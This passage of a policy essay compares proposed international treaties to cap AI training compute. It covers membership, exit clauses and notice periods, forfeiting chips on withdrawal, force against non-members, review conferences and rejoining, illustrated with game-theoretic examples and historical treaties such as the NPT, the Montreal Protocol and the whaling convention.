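Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a more open design. Any state could join, and all members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limits. But the draft has no voting rule and leaves the creation of a permanent agency to later negotiations. The treaty would take effect after two ratifications, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without changing anything.

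Miotti would also ban members from possessing or using any system above the cap of 10²⁴ operations, including systems that already exist. The United States would lose the lead that Scher and colleagues' draft could preserve. That would weaken China's grounds for calling the cap biased but give American negotiators much more reason to reject it.

A third idea is to copy Intelsat, the satellite organisation that gave its largest investor the most votes. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, proposed it in 2025 as a model for an international project to build AI as capable as people. Members would own the project together and share its commercial benefits. Such a project could keep allies without a comparable system of their own, because they would lose access if they left. It would do less to reassure China, which might see the same American control that the Soviet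 Union saw in Intelsat. Because the project is meant to build powerful AI, members would need to agree separate limits if they wanted to slow down.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would require audits of the most powerful models. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. How open the treaty is would depend on which countries belong to the network. The network that governments launched in 2024 did not include China, and a Chinese company would hardly accept a pause ordered by a group of America's partners, even though technical experts may seem fairer judges than two rival governments.

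| Proposal | Who can join | Who decides | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Any state | The United States and China, each with a veto | Supervised access to chips, and continued use of existing models |
| Miotti | Any state | All members review the limits, and later an agency adjusts them | A promise to negotiate over sharing benefits |
| Intelsat model | States that invest | Investors, largely in proportion to their shares | Use of a jointly owned system and a share of its income |
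| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States that accept audits | A network of AI safety institutes | Freedom to develop AI that passes the audits |

Sharing benefits could mean sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn, a distinction Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues drew in 2025. Any of these would give poorer members something to lose by leaving, but would do little to keep the United States in, because it would be paying for the benefits instead of receiving them.

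### Why an exit clause can attract members

A government is more willing to sign an agreement it can leave. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A state can join knowing it can leave if the agreement turns out badly, and it may accept stricter duties for the same reason.

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans use a model to work out which states need this insurance most. In the model, an organisation has a powerful core and some weak states that expect to be outvoted. Once everyone has joined, the core can change the rules in its own favour.

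Suppose the weak states gain 4 from the original rules and would lose 3 by leaving without a legal right to do so. The core can then take up to 7 from them before they leave, which would put them at −3, worse off than if they had never joined. The core can take only 4 if they have a right to leave freely, and nothing if they have a veto. Weak states that foresee this will refuse to join without an exit right or a veto.

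Data on 264 organisations founded between 1944 and 2014 fit this theory. Exit clauses appear in 41% of those that decide unanimously, 57% of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. After allowing for other differences, such as the subject of the organisation, Daßler and colleagues estimate that the probability of having an exit clause is about 40% with unanimous voting and almost 70% without it. They don't claim that the voting rule causes the exit clause, since founders choose both together.

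An exit right can backfire when a state gains something by leaving. For example, the state might be able to train AI without limits while its rival still obeyed them. Suppose this advantage is worth 6 and staying in the agreement is worth 4. Without an exit right, leaving is worth 6 − 3 = 3, so the state will stay. An exit right raises the value of leaving to the full 6, so the state will go. The advantage disappears if the rival drops its own limits in response, as the United States or China almost certainly would.

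Daßler and colleagues cite earlier research finding that exit clauses did not generally make exit more likely. They expect the clauses to make exit more likely if power shifts among the members or the nature of their cooperation changes. The European Union may be an example. In their account, countries in eastern Europe wanted a right to exit before they joined, as protection against future policies. The clause probably made it easier for the United Kingdom, an old and powerful member, to leave.

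In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China would have vetoes, so they would need the insurance of an easy exit less than any other member. They would also have the most to gain by leaving. The model suggests giving smaller members an easy exit and these two a hard one, but either country seems very unlikely to accept a stricter exit clause than smaller members have.

### Four, six or twelve months

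All three drafts with an exit clause let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke would require four months' notice, Miotti six, and Scher and colleagues twelve.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could build a data centre. If a non-member has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting work on a data centre, the members need to be free to respond before it is ready. The shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months, but builders have completed one facility for advanced AI in about four, and Finke uses the shorter figure. In Koremenos and Nau's study of 86 agreements, only about 28% had notice periods that short.

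The calculation assumes that a member gives notice on the day construction begins. If it needed two months to discover the project and decide what to do, it would be free too late under any of the three clauses:

| Notice period | When the member is free of the cap | Delay after the outsider's data centre is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 6 | 2 months |
| 6 months | Month 8 | 4 months |
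| 12 months | Month 14 | 10 months |

A two-month delay might not matter much to a country that already had more chips and data centres than the outsider, but ten months would be much harder to accept. Finke also assumes a cap near the size of today's largest training runs. Under the much lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider would need only about 1,000 advanced chips and could put them in an existing building, so four months might be too long.

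A longer notice period gives the other members more time to bargain. The postal union's one-year notice period left its members time to agree on new rates in September 2019. With four months' notice, the United States would have left by that February unless the members had met much sooner. Yet North Korea reversed its first withdrawal from the NPT within three months, so even a short period can be enough if the governments are already talking.

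Finke adds a fixed term of five years, which the members could extend by two. A dissatisfied state might then wait for the term to end instead of withdrawing and facing penalties. But AI companies could spend the last year preparing to race. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons also shows that avoiding formal withdrawal may achieve little. The two countries extended it for five years in 2021 and neither formally withdrew, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired.

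### Can a state leave if it has to give up its chips?

Under Scher and colleagues' clause, a departing state must use its twelve months of notice to send its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would check that it could no longer train or run dangerous systems. *Article XV*, a version of the clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the council's role to an international agency.

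These conditions preserve a legal right to leave but come close to a ban in practice, because a former member would be worse off than a member, which could keep using its chips under supervision. Most arms treaties let a state that leaves build whatever the treaty prohibited. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier exit clauses.

A government that wanted more powerful AI would never give up its chips to leave. It would cheat in secret, or announce its departure and keep the chips. Suppose staying is worth 10 to it and leaving without the chips is worth 2, while keeping the chips and racing is worth 20 if the other members allow it and −30 if they stop it. The government would then do better to keep the chips and race than to stay if it thinks the chance of being stopped is below 20%. The members could probably stop a small country,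 but neither the United States nor China could be nearly as confident of stopping the other.

The clause would therefore restrict small members tightly and the two leaders only loosely, which is a kind of bias. It is also unclear whether a council member that had given notice would keep its veto. If it did, it could reject every proposed destination for its own chips. The clause would still help in one way, because a great power that kept its chips would clearly be breaking the treaty, and the others would gain a legal right to respond that they don't have after a lawful exit.

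Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left. Under these methods, a state that left could lose computing power without a war, but each government would worry that its rival might use the switch during a crisis over Taiwan.

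Negotiators could also choose milder rules. Helfer describes investment treaties that go on protecting existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaties end. Similarly, an AI treaty could keep a former member's existing chips under inspection for several years. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer ended its inspection agreement. Under a similar rule for AI, China would return the chips it had bought from other members and keep the ones it had made. Both rules would give a state more reason to leave lawfully, though the remaining members would be less safe.

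### Force against states that never joined

Scher and colleagues would also allow members to stop dangerous projects in countries outside the treaty. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to explain its target publicly, could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow the government, and would have to stop once the project ended.

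A non-member could fairly object that it never agreed to the limit. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and training an AI system isn't one in any ordinary sense. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. They also cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test as a precedent, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not involve air strikes.

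The procedure makes the problem worse. A single member could attack on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block any finding against itself. To countries without a seat, this could look like two great powers giving themselves permission to bomb their competitors.

The best argument for using force against outsiders is that a superintelligence built anywhere might kill people everywhere, most of whom had no say in the project. Restraining outsiders would also remove one reason for members to leave. Five European states left the mine ban because a dangerous neighbour wasn't bound by it. MIRI expects that members would seldom need force if they controlled the supply of chips, because outsiders couldn't replace their chips as they wore out.

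Force could still drive members away. After the attacks on Iran, Iranian lawmakers called for leaving the NPT. Requiring a large majority of members to approve an attack would make it look fairer, but the vote might come after the targeted project had finished.

### Limits that members can change

A member that can change a rule it dislikes has less reason to leave. Miotti provides for a review conference at least once a year, and Scher and colleagues for one every three years. The interval matters because a fixed cap on computing power becomes looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cap would be 3 times looser after one year, 27 times after three and 243 times after five.

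The proposed treaty would restrict research and let the head of its technical staff tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The conference held every three years would therefore matter less for safety than for giving other members a chance to complain.

Review conferences have a modest record. The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document, and the treaty has never been amended. Almost all members have stayed anyway. The conferences may have given them a useful place to raise complaints, but members might have stayed without them.

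Under the Montreal Protocol, if consensus fails, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing members can tighten existing limits for everyone without a new round of ratification. Members have tightened the limits several times, and no member has left.

The whaling convention shows how a majority's power to change the rules can drive a member out. In 1982 a majority voted to stop commercial whaling, but a member could exempt itself by objecting in time. Norway objected, and it still hunts whales as a member. Japan gave up its objection under American pressure, spent decades trying to overturn the ban and left in 2019. The exemption seems to have kept Norway in, but only by excusing it from the main rule. An AI cap would not work if the United States or China had a similar exemption.

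In an AI treaty, a dissatisfied member might want looser limits. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, if China were frozen in second place, it could ask for a higher limit every year and the United States could veto every request. Finke's proposal would give such a member more power. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the limit, and the agreement would end if the members could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. China could then demand better terms without giving notice of withdrawal. The drawback is that a government that only wanted to race could use the same rule.

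Conditions for ending or loosening an AI agreement would be hard to write. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements, including the NPT and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Members could agree to raise the limit after a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. One database attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

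Safety tests can also mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

### Coming back

About half of the states that leave international organisations eventually return, but many stay away for years. Simple rules for rejoining can shorten the absence. The United States left the Paris climate agreement on 4 November 2020 and rejoined on 19 February 2021, because a new president only had to notify the UN and wait 30 days. It gave notice again in January 2025, and the ease of rejoining may have made this second departure seem less serious.

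A state can also use its return to get better terms. Iceland was subject to the whaling convention's ban on commercial whaling before it left, but when it rejoined in 2002, it attached a reservation to the ban. If an AI treaty allowed this, members that wanted an exemption would have a reason to leave and rejoin.

The American absence in 2020–21 lasted 107 days, and even an absence that short could be long enough to train a powerful model. If returning states could keep whatever they already had, a government could leave, train the model and come back with a permanent advantage. Miotti's ban on possessing such systems would require it to give the model up, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy. A government sure of its new lead might also decide not to return.
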